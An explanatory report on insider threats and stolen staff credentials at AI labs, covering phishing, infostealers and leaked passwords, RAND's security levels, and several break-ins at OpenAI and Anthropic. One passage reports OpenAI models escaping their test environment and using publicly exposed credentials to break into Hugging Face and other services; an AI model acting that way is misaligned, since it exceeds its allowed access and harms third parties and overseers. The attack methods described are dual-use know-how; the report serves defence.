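# Protecting AI labs against insider threats and compromised staff credentials

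## What is an insider threat at an AI lab, and what is at stake?

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation, or an attacker using that person's account, harms the organisation, intentionally or not. The most famous cases involve spies inside intelligence agencies, but employees who leave with the customer list are more common. AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable AI models, face the same risk. Their property is unusual because a single set of files can hold work that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and many of the ideas behind it would fit in an email. Staff need access to much of this material every day to do their jobs.

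### Three kinds of insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees, even after they leave.

A malicious insider intends harm. CISA gives the motives as personal gain and grievance, with examples such as a missed promotion, a dismissal, or the hope, which CISA calls false, that stolen documents will advance a career. Some malicious insiders work with outside criminals who recruited them. A few join with hostile plans already made, but according to *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, most known insiders turned hostile only after joining. This limits what checks at hiring can do, though known cases may underrepresent well-trained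 plants, who are the insiders an employer is least likely to discover.

Careless insiders cause harm without intending to. CISA distinguishes negligence, where people know a rule and ignore it (for example, by putting off security updates), from accidents, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor.

A compromised insider is an honest person whose account someone else controls, and who may not know it. CISA classes an employee who clicks a link in a phishing email (a forged message designed to steal a password or install malware) as an accidental threat. That fits the employee but leaves out the attacker, who means harm and now works under the employee's name. Security practitioners tend to treat this case as a separate category. Morey Haber of the security vendor BeyondTrust did so in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine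 Identities on Radar* (2026), a report on CISA's September 2026 revision of its insider guide.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), a study of 354 organisations, attributed 53 per cent of incidents to negligence, 27 per cent to malice and 20 per cent to stolen credentials. Credential thefts cost the most, about $842,000 per incident, compared with roughly $745,000 for each of the other two kinds. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the study. Every organisation in it had already suffered a serious incident, so the figures show the mix of incidents but not how often an ordinary company has one. The mix also depends on who classifies the incidents, since a phished employee could be counted under negligence or credential theft.

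Some researchers extend the term to AI systems that misuse the access they were given. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* urges the US government to adapt its insider programmes to the models it deploys, and *I'm Sorry Dave* proposes a single taxonomy for human and AI insiders.

### One login, from laptop to research systems

A researcher at an AI lab starts the day by typing a password into the company's login page. The password is a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a computer system. Because passwords leak, the page also asks for a second proof, a practice called multi-factor authentication. The second proof might be a code from a phone app, a touch on a small hardware key, or a passkey, which is a login key that stays with the user's device or account and works only on the genuine site.

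The researcher then opens the code repository, the chat system, the shared documents and the console that starts jobs on the research computers, without entering a password for any of them. This works through single sign-on, in which the company's login service confirms the researcher's identity to each system. Single sign-on relies on federation, which is the term NIST, the US standards agency, uses for passing identity and login information between networked systems. Staff need one login instead of twenty, and the security team can enforce strong checks and shut down accounts in one place. But a thief who gets through that login can open everything the researcher can.

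When a researcher logs in, the browser receives a session token, a small record (usually a cookie) that it sends back with every later request so that the researcher doesn't have to log in again. Anyone who copies the token can continue the session from another machine without a password, and often without a second proof of identity, because the login that required both is already over. Programs also hold credentials that can be copied. A script that launches training runs overnight cannot touch a hardware key, so it typically keeps its own access key, sometimes in an ordinary file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, treats passwords, keys and cookies alike as credentials that an attacker can abuse.

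Suppose the researcher's account downloads 400 internal documents at eleven one night. The log records the account name, the time, the file names, and perhaps the device and network address, but not who was using the account or why. The credentials are valid whether the researcher is collecting papers to take to a rival or a thief in another country is using the researcher's stolen session token, so tools that look for break-ins raise no alert. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that with legitimate credentials it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" whether malice, a mistake or a compromised account lies behind an action. His company has an interest in saying so, but the difficulty follows from how logins work.

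An alert can flag suspicious activity on an account, but someone still has to find out who was responsible. A thief may connect from an unfamiliar device, or search clumsily for things the researcher would find at once. But if the thief works through malware on the researcher's own laptop, the device and network address will look normal. A disloyal researcher can also claim that someone hacked the account, and such claims are sometimes true.

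The remedies, however, differ. Stronger logins keep out credential thieves but do not stop employees from misusing their own accounts. Vetting staff and treating them well may influence how employees behave, but has no effect on thieves. Limiting what each account can access helps against both. RAND likewise says that its measures for reducing insider risk also reduce the risk from outsiders who "masquerade as insiders".

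### What an attacker would want

Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves. Someone who copies them can run the model if they also know its architecture, or basic structure, which they might be able to work out from the weights. RAND built its study around weights because they are expensive to produce but the finished model is cheap to run. Producing them takes computing power, data and unpublished methods. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word).

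Theft also removes the lab's safeguards. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained that the lab cannot monitor a model running on somebody else's computers and that the thief can train away its refusals. A better model may come out within months, but that does not make the stolen one any safer in the hands of someone who wants to do something terrible. Nevo granted that newer models matter more if the worry is competition between countries, though he thought a thief might still gain years.

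Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, includes new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and methods of running it more cheaply. Such knowledge is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But the thief needs the computers, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them. The study takes no position on which methods labs ought to keep secret. A lab usually loses when a general improvement it developed spreads, but whether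 everyone else loses is contested.

A staff account may give an attacker access to unreleased models, which are valuable even if the attacker never copies the weights. The attacker can query the models directly or collect enough answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. RAND describes how an attacker could use a stolen staff login to reset the limit on a customer account's queries and then harvest answers through that account. An internal coding assistant that can read a lab's whole codebase may also show users code that their own accounts could not open.

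A lab's plans are also at stake, including its research directions, release dates and business strategy. CISA counts people who know an organisation's strategy and future plans as insiders. People can use these plans without technical skill, and much of this information will be in email and slides.

Some of these targets are easier than others to keep in one place, and weights are well suited to it. The files for a leading model run to terabytes, so a copy on its way out is easier to notice or stop. Most people who work with a model do not need unrestricted access to its files, so the lab can keep the weights on a few servers and give staff an interface that resists copying. This is workable, though limited by the need to keep the weights online to serve customers.

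Know-how is spread across code on laptops, shared documents, chat threads, slides for the leadership, and people's heads. Some of it amounts to a single short idea. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 study pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Someone using an ordinary staff account, with chat and documents open all day, could therefore probably reach know-how well before reaching weights.

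The security of a model's weights depends on everyone who can read them. Nevo made this point with a calculation. He doubted that the head of any leading lab could name 50 employees whom they were at least 98 per cent sure would never steal the weights. Even if such a list existed and all 50 could read the weights, the chance that at least one would steal them would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98^50). With ten people, it would be about 18 per cent. The 98 per cent figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that people act independently, but it is hard to dispute that the risk rises as more people have access. The same reasoning applies to stolen accounts if the 2 per cent is the chance that someone takes over a given login.

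### RAND's scale of attackers and its five security levels

How much protection a lab needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attacks into five categories by the resources behind them and defined five matching security levels. Security level 3, for example, would probably stop a category 3 attack.

| Level | Attacker | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
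| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

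RAND places insiders and crime syndicates together at level 3 because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. A lab at level 2 may therefore have done all the standard things well and still have no defence designed with its own staff in mind, and RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks for such a lab. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach level 5, the highest level, and that getting there would probably require help from national security agencies.

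The same study lists 38 routes to the weights in nine categories. One category, "compromising existing credentials", covers four routes: tricking staff, guessing passwords, using credentials left exposed, and expanding limited access. Another, "human intelligence", includes bribery, extortion and placing a trained candidate in a job. States use these methods too, so an insider backed by a government is a harder problem than the table's third row suggests. RAND also warns that strength against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

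All of this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, only two of whom were specialists in insider threats, and its feasibility scores for each route are rough averages of opinion. The interviewees disagreed a good deal about what the most capable states can do, but largely agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attackers, drew up a parallel set of levels for know-how, and identified 44 attack routes, six of them new. Their 20 experts rated several routes as feasible even for the weakest attacker in the table, who has a few days and $1,000. These included exposed credentials, social engineering (tricking staff), and former employees. According to the study, such routes require very little skill because they succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes.

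## How do staff logins end up in stolen data, and how often do they still work?

RAND's experts thought even an amateur could use some exposed credentials, and most of these leak outside the lab's own systems. For example, an employee might use the same password for a hobby forum and the company login, or publish a script that contains an access key. The lab gets no warning, and the login may go on sale years later.

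### Passwords from a breached website

A careful website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. At each login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the hashes can still guess passwords by hashing several billion candidates and looking for matches. This is quick with older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1, so newer ones such as bcrypt are deliberately slow. A good site also adds a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so the thief has to attack each user's password separately instead of all of them at once.

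*Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2017) measured how much stolen login data criminals hold. The team, from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, gathered 1.9 billion usernames and passwords leaked from online services and could eventually read 76 per cent of the passwords. Many were already in plain text, and the team recovered 36 per cent of the hashed ones by testing them against a dictionary of 3.4 billion candidate passwords. It recovered 86 per cent of LinkedIn's 112 million passwords but none from Dropbox or Tumblr, whose leaked files lacked the salts.

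Criminals pass lists of stolen logins around privately before the public sees them. Thomas and colleagues found over 3,500 leaks on public sites, containing about 123 million logins in total. Another 258 files from members-only forums contained 1.8 billion. Several of the big collections apparently came from breaches in 2012 to 2014 and reached public forums only years later.

Someone with a list of stolen logins can use a program to try each username and password at other sites, an attack called credential stuffing. It works only on people who reuse passwords. Among 22 million email addresses that appeared in more than one of seven large leaks, 17 per cent had the same password in at least two. An earlier study of only about 6,000 accounts found 43 per cent. An attacker targeting a particular lab can search the list for email addresses at its domain, or match personal addresses to the names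 of its staff on a professional networking site.

An outside service may also hold access tokens, which can be more useful to a thief than a password. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, includes the case of Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer database Salesforce. Thieves took the tokens that let Drift read its customers' Salesforce data and used them to copy that data, without needing any of those customers' employees to enter a password on a fake login page.

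### Malware on a work or home computer

An infostealer is malware that runs once on a computer, copies the passwords and session tokens saved in the browser, and sends them to its operator, who then doesn't have to crack any passwords. People install it by accident, often while trying to download something legitimate. In one newer trick, a web page shows a fake CAPTCHA, a test that a visitor is human, and tells the visitor to open a command window and paste in a line of text that downloads the malware. Verizon found this method in only 2.7 per cent of the attacks that one set of browser defences blocked, but warns that it also fools technically skilled people.

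Some attackers also tailor their bait to engineers. Verizon describes spies who pose as recruiters and ask a candidate to fix a code repository that contains malware. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository reached the trending list on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, before anyone found the malware in it, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*.

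The infected machine doesn't have to belong to the lab. Staff check work email on a home computer, or sign in there to a browser that copies saved passwords between devices, and the lab's security software does not run on that computer. Even where security software does run, it misses many infections. SpyCloud (2026), a company that collects stolen logins and sells warnings about them, counted 13.2 million infostealer infections in 2025, with about 50 logins in each, and found antivirus or similar tools on 40 per cent of the infected devices.

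An infostealer record is more useful to a buyer than an entry in an old password list. The old entry has an email address and a password, perhaps cracked from a breach ten years ago, and the buyer must guess where else it might work. The infostealer record has the username and password saved in the browser along with the address of the login page, so someone can search a large collection for a lab's login page and find its staff in seconds. The password was probably current on the day of the infection. The record may also contain device details that help a thief imitate the device, and session tokens that may keep working after the owner changes the password.

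SpyCloud says it recovered 8.6 billion stolen session cookies in 2025 and describes them as live access. Many must have expired before anyone could use them, since some sites end a session within hours while others keep it open for weeks, and most will have belonged to sites of no interest to a spy. The figure is therefore a better guide to the size of the trade than to the number of stolen logins that still work.

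Infostealers also explain a widely reported scare about an AI lab. In early 2025 a hacker using the name "emirking" offered 20 million OpenAI logins for sale on BreachForums, a criminal marketplace. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that its systems were compromised (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Finds No Evidence of Breach*, 2025). Kela, a threat-intelligence firm, found every login in the hacker's sample among its own store of more than a billion infostealer records. The logins came from more than a dozen sources and several families of malware, so they were almost certainly stolen from ordinary users' infected computers, not from a staff database. Kela could check only the sample, and nobody outside has confirmed the figure of 20 million. The advertisement later disappeared.

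Some thieves use the logins they steal, and others sell them. Verizon looked at offers from access brokers, criminals who break into organisations and sell the access. An ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. At those prices, the weakest type of attacker RAND describes, with a budget of $1,000, could buy an ordinary employee's account at a typical company. A login to a leading AI lab would presumably cost more, if the broker recognised what it was.

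### Fake login pages and helpful callers

Phishing tricks people into giving away their own passwords. A phishing kit is a ready-made copy of a login page with a script that emails whatever the victim types to the attacker. Thomas and colleagues studied 10,037 kits and found that 83 per cent also recorded the victim's location, 18 per cent asked for a phone number and 16 per cent recorded the type of device. Google and many other services ask for extra proof of identity when a login comes from an unusual place or device, and these details help a thief imitate the victim's normal login.

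Phishing kits can now get past multi-factor authentication. SpyCloud names Tycoon 2FA as one of several services that rent out pages that sit between the victim and the real site. The page sends the victim's password to the real site, shows the victim the site's request for a code, and sends the code back. The real site then issues a session token, and the page keeps a copy. The victim is logged in as usual and may notice nothing.

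Attackers increasingly phone employees instead of emailing them. Verizon describes a common pattern in which the attacker floods an employee's inbox with spam, then contacts them on Microsoft Teams, posing as the help desk, and offers to fix the problem if they share their screen. In practice campaigns run by employers, a median of about 2 per cent of staff fell for phone-based lures, against 1.4 per cent for email. That comparison rests on only 35 phone campaigns, against 8,395 by email, so the gap could easily shrink with more data.

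### Credentials left in public

Developers sometimes leave a program's access key in code they publish. Deleting the key from the latest version does not help much, because the tools that track code changes keep every earlier version, and someone may already have copied it. The developer needs to cancel the key, which requires knowing that it leaked.

Finding and trying such credentials used to take some effort, but in 2026 AI models did it without any criminal prompting them. During internal tests that July, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later updated its statement about the incident to say that its models had also found and used publicly exposed credentials for individual accounts on other services. They used four accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident and a few more in other tests.

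Four accounts are not many, and the company was reporting on itself, but the admission is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* (2026) that the incident gave a glimpse of what a typical attacker will be able to do within months, because freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only a few months. His post also recommends OpenAI's security products. Still, a leaked key in an obscure repository used to be fairly safe because somebody had to find it and bother to try it, and software that does both at scale removes that protection.

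### How many leaked logins still work

Thomas and colleagues could check the stolen passwords against Google's own user accounts, which almost nobody else can do. The team counted how many matched the user's current Google password, then made those users choose a new one. It also estimated how much more likely these accounts were to be hijacked than a random Google account.

| How the password leaked | Google users found | Password still valid | Odds of hijacking, against a random account |
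|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of another service | 751 million | 6.9% | about 12 times |
| Malware that records typing | 1,616 | 11.9% | about 39 times |
| Phishing kit | 2.3 million | 24.8% | about 463 times |

The breach figure probably understates password reuse, because many of the passwords were years old, some users had changed theirs, and Google had already reset others after earlier leaks. For phishing, the age of the password seems to have mattered little within the year of the study. Passwords stolen in the first six months matched 23 per cent of the time and those stolen in the last six months 24 per cent, so most victims evidently never found out. The malware sample is small and predates the infostealer trade in its present form. All of these were consumer accounts, and people may choose their work passwords more carefully, or their employers may require them to.

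The clearest case of old logins still working at companies is the 2024 theft from customers of Snowflake, a cloud service on which businesses store and analyse data. Pernet (2024), in *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion*, reported that a criminal group had copied data from about 165 organisations. These included Santander and Ticketmaster, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, found that exposed credentials had let the thieves in at every victim that hired it. According to a Mandiant post quoted by TechTarget, the credentials for at least 79.7 per cent of the accounts the thieves used had leaked before, mostly through infostealer malware on computers that did not belong to Snowflake.

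Some of those infections dated from 2020, and a password stolen then still gave access to a company's data more than three years later because nobody had changed it. The accounts also had no second login factor or list of permitted network addresses, and some of the infected machines belonged to contractors who also used them for personal activities, SecurityWeek reported.

Mandiant calculated the 79.7 per cent by looking back at the history of accounts that the thieves got into, so it isn't the share of leaked logins that work. The thieves may have tried many other logins that failed, and nobody has published how many.

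Verizon's figures cover far more cases but have the same limit. Between November 2024 and October 2025, Verizon collected cases from police forces, forensic firms, insurers and its own investigators, and it analysed more than 22,000 breaches. Leaving aside staff mistakes and misuse, stolen or guessed credentials were the first step in 13 per cent, down from 22 per cent a year earlier. Part of the fall is because Verizon now counts attacks that begin with a deceptive conversation separately. Under the old method, the figure would have been 16 per cent. Software flaws were the most common first step, at 31 per cent. But credentials played a part at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches, more than anything else, because intruders who enter through a flaw go on to steal logins inside.

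Other firms rank the causes differently. Sophos (2026), a security company, saw its cases shift the other way, from software flaws towards compromised credentials. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributed 83 per cent of the compromises it counted in the second half of 2025 to identity compromise. The firms have different customers and define their categories differently, so I don't expect a single ranking to hold for every kind of organisation.

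Verizon also reports that 73 per cent of ransomware victims had a credential leak in the year before the attack, half of them within 95 days of it. SpyCloud treats this as proof that leaks give advance warning, but leaks are too frequent for the overlap to prove that. In the same data, small organisations had a median of seven leak events a year, or one every seven or eight weeks, and larger ones had about 20. A leak in the 95 days before any given date would therefore be unremarkable. Without a comparison group of companies that were not attacked, we can't tell from the overlap how often the leak led to the break-in.

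The closest figure to what a lab would want comes from Verizon, whose researchers compared current passwords in Active Directory, the Microsoft system many companies use for staff accounts, with those in known breaches. A median of 4 per cent of accounts used a breached password, according to a summary by Descope, a login-software vendor. Fewer than 1 per cent failed the usual rules on length and complexity, so most of the breached passwords looked strong.

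A match of this kind does not prove that the employee's own login leaked, because two strangers can choose the same password. SpyCloud's figure is much higher, at four in ten corporate users in its data, but it counts anyone who reused an exposed password on any account, not only the work account.

### An estimate for a lab with 3,000 staff

These figures allow a rough calculation for an imaginary lab.

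| Step | Share | People left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | | 3,000 | Assumed, but any real lab knows its own number |
| Have a password in stolen data | 40% | 1,200 | Guess |
| Still use that password at work | 10% | 120 | Between the breach and malware rates in Thomas and colleagues, which concern personal accounts |
| Have a work account that needs only a password | 2% | 2.4 | Guess |

The result is about 120 live passwords and two or three accounts that a stranger could simply open. Applying Verizon's 4 per cent to 3,000 people also gives 120. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the two methods count slightly different things.

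The last step matters most and has the weakest support. Verizon found that 37 per cent of organisations had at least one administrator account without a second factor on a cloud computing service. Such gaps are therefore common, but the figure doesn't give the share of accounts affected. If 2 per cent is right and the gaps fall at random, the chance that at least one of the 120 accounts is open is about 91 per cent (1 − 0.98^120). The gaps probably don't fall at random, because old test accounts and contractors' accounts are the most likely to have both a stale password and no second factor. This would raise the number of open accounts. With more pessimistic guesses at every step (60, 25 and 5 per cent), the lab would have about 22 open accounts, and with optimistic ones (20, 7 and 0.5 per cent) it would probably have none.

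The calculation also leaves out stolen session tokens and access keys, which work even if the account has a second factor. I know of no published figure for how many are circulating from a company of this size.

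## How have outsiders got into AI labs through staff and contractor accounts?

The publicly known break-ins at AI labs don't appear to have relied on a leaked password alone, though a lab with 3,000 staff may well have a few accounts that one would open. Five of these break-ins, all at OpenAI or Anthropic, have been described in enough detail to examine. In two of the five, the outsiders were security researchers working under a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays people to find and report flaws. They meant no harm, but a thief could have got in the same way.

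### Staff discussions at OpenAI, 2023

Some time before the end of April 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The hacker read an online forum where employees discussed their work and took details of how the company designed its AI technology, but did not reach any code or the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024, and Fortune (2024) and CryptoSlate summarised its report.

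OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a meeting that April. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a hacker working for a state would also try to look like a private individual.

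The public still doesn't know how the hacker got in. The known facts fit either a stolen staff login or a flaw in the messaging software, so nobody outside OpenAI can say which control would have kept the hacker out. Once inside, the hacker only had to read employees' messages to each other. A lab can reduce that exposure by moving sensitive technical discussions into smaller groups, though researchers then learn less from colleagues on other teams.

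### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks that would normally take experts months. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model so that they could repair their own software before attackers had anything similar.

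A handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord started using the model the same day. The group gathers information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg first reported the access two weeks later, on 21 April, and nearly everything published since about how the group got in is based on its report.

According to that account, the group needed a login and the model's web address. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the login belonged to a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group guessed the address from the pattern Anthropic had used for its earlier models.

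Part of what the Discord group knew about that pattern came from a break-in at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models, partly by giving feedback on them. Hackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool, according to Tom's Hardware. The stolen material revealed some of Anthropic's past practices. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group used this information to work out where the new model would be. After the break-in, Mercor faced several class action lawsuits over leaked personal information, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

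Most headlines were about the guessed web address, but the login probably mattered more. Contractors, customers and former employees all see a lab's web addresses, so a lab can't expect a naming pattern to stay secret. A well-designed system is built on the assumption that strangers know the address, so it checks whether each account is allowed to use what is there.

#### Did someone steal the contractor's login?

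The better-sourced account of how a group got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview is that a contractor's worker belonged to the group and used their own access. It comes from the person who says they did it. Gizmodo quotes Bloomberg's description of its source, a member of the group who exploited the access they had "as a worker at a third-party contractor for Anthropic". Some accounts instead call the contractor's credentials "compromised", which suggests that someone stole them. *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, a post by the security vendor PointGuard AI, uses that word, but it was summarising Bloomberg's reporting. The vendor may not have meant theft, since security writers also tend to call a credential compromised whenever the wrong people use it.

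The wording matters because a passkey might have kept out a thief, but not friends whom the account holder wanted to let in. The contractor was an insider under CISA's definition and, according to Bloomberg's reporting, acted deliberately, though apparently out of curiosity rather than for money or revenge.

Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use Mythos but don't establish how it got in. The account of how it got in comes from an anonymous source, who had good reason to blur identifying details. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", which fits the source's story but doesn't confirm the details about the worker, the login or the guess.

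#### What the group reached, and who noticed

The group could query the model. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group copied the weights. Bloomberg's source also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody else has confirmed this.

The members told Bloomberg that they were curious and had kept away from hacking tasks. SiliconANGLE adds that they reportedly did so to avoid detection. Monitoring that looks for dangerous requests can miss this kind of use, because someone who asks a restricted model ordinary questions from a valid account at a company that tests models looks much like an employee at work.

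Journalists seem to have noticed the group before Anthropic did. The group had been using the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published its report, and two days later Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, still described the group as having access. Anthropic could have known earlier and kept quiet to watch the group, but that would have meant letting strangers keep using a model it considered dangerous.

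Anthropic told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it had detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. It said this one day after the story broke, when its investigation could hardly have got far. The statement also defines the damage narrowly, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos over what people could do with it, and that risk is much the same whichever company's computers the group went through.

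#### What would have stopped it

The missing control was most likely a list, for each account, of the models it could use. If the contractor's employer had assigned this worker to evaluate Mythos, the worker would presumably have known the address. The need to guess it suggests that the account could open the model even though nobody had told its owner where to find it. That would happen if Anthropic or the contractor had approved the whole vendor environment for any model and relied on people not knowing the addresses of new ones. This is an inference from limited reporting, but it would explain why a guess worked on the first day.

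Tying the login to one person's device might have kept the other members out, though the worker could still have typed questions on their behalf.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Nevo's calculation about trusted employees supports him. If 2,000 people could use the model and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86 per cent (1 − 0.999^2000). But the leak came through a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic, so a lab that counts only the people at its approved customers will miss those who work for its own suppliers.

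Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too, which goes further than the evidence. A state might well have found a similar contractor, but this group had a member in the right job, and its success is weak evidence that anyone else had one.

### Two infected devices at OpenAI, May 2026

Programmers build software largely out of packages, which are code that other people publish for anyone to use. In a software supply-chain attack, someone puts malware in a package for developers to install. On 11 May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP did this to TanStack, a popular set of tools for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* counted 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, and more than 170 packages from various publishers that attackers compromised the same day.

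The malware reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, the malware used their access to get into some of the company's internal code repositories and search them for credentials. Neither employee had to be tricked by a fake login page, and a stronger login would not have helped much, because the malware was running on devices where they had already logged in.

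OpenAI says the attackers took only "limited credential material" from the repositories, and no other information or code. It found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials or that the attack had affected customer data. But the repositories held the certificates that phones and computers use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. With a stolen certificate, a criminal could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June.

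OpenAI left the old Mac certificate valid for about a month, because revoking it at once could have stopped customers from installing or opening the real apps. In the meantime, it arranged for Apple's checks to reject anything newly signed with the certificate. This was probably a sensible compromise, though a user who deliberately overrode the Mac's warnings could still have run a fake app.

OpenAI identified the malicious activity itself, but does not explain how. The TanStack attack was already in the news, so the company may have known what to look for. OpenAI then isolated the devices and accounts, ended the employees' sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and hired an outside forensics firm.

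OpenAI also said that blocking recently published packages would have prevented the compromise. Malicious packages often come to light within hours or days, so a short wait avoids many of them. After an earlier supply-chain attack, OpenAI had begun introducing this and other settings on its developers' machines in stages, but these two devices did not have them yet.

Every fact about the damage comes from OpenAI, which has reason to understate it. Its admission about the missing settings makes its account more credible, since it could easily have left that out.

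### From a public forum to OpenAI's code, July 2026

In 2026 Hacktron, a small company that sells security tools, looked for flaws at the companies that build leading AI models. Its researchers reached one of OpenAI's private code repositories on 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes how they got in.

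They started at the forum where OpenAI's customers help one another, which runs on outside software called Discourse. A flaw in how Discourse handled images gave them control of the forum's server. A separate flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on let them into the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, and into those people's accounts on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Some of those people worked for OpenAI, and one had connected Codex to the company's repositories on GitHub, a service that stores code. Anyone who controlled that employee's Codex account could work on OpenAI's internal software.

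To prove it, the researchers had the employee's Codex account propose a harmless change to an internal repository. They then stopped, and say they did not study or download the source code. Bradbury describes them entering one employee's account, while Tom's Hardware refers to "some" employees' accounts. The flaw exposed many accounts, so both may be right. Tom's Hardware also reports that the hijacked account was linked to the employee's Slack (a workplace chat service) and email, which a real thief would presumably have read.

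The attack took less than 72 hours, according to a post by the researchers quoted in CBS News's *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that they spent under $3,000 on AI. They used a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, with some restrictions relaxed for approved security researchers. An older Claude had found the image flaw but could not produce a reliable attack on it, and a newer one did so overnight. The cost and skill needed therefore fell during a single project, though the researchers were professionals who knew where to look.

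OpenAI seems to have learned of the break-in from the researchers' report. It fixed its part of the problem within about 14 hours and paid them a $6,500 bounty, in effect acknowledging that the flaw was real. Discourse fixed the fault in its own software. Nobody has disputed Hacktron's account of what it reached.

The researchers did not use an employee's password, and a second factor at the login page would not have stopped them. The failure was a lack of separation between accounts. A login to a public discussion forum, which needs little protection, should not open an account that can change private code. A lab could require staff to use separate accounts for the forum. It could also require them to prove their identity again before a coding tool can access an internal repository, which would have stopped the researchers even with both flaws in place.

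### Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems, October 2026

Former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded the cybersecurity startup Cathedral in 2026. On 26 October the Washington Post reported that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, citing a draft of Cathedral's own findings. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

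The agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. They gained access to meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours don't include those attempts.

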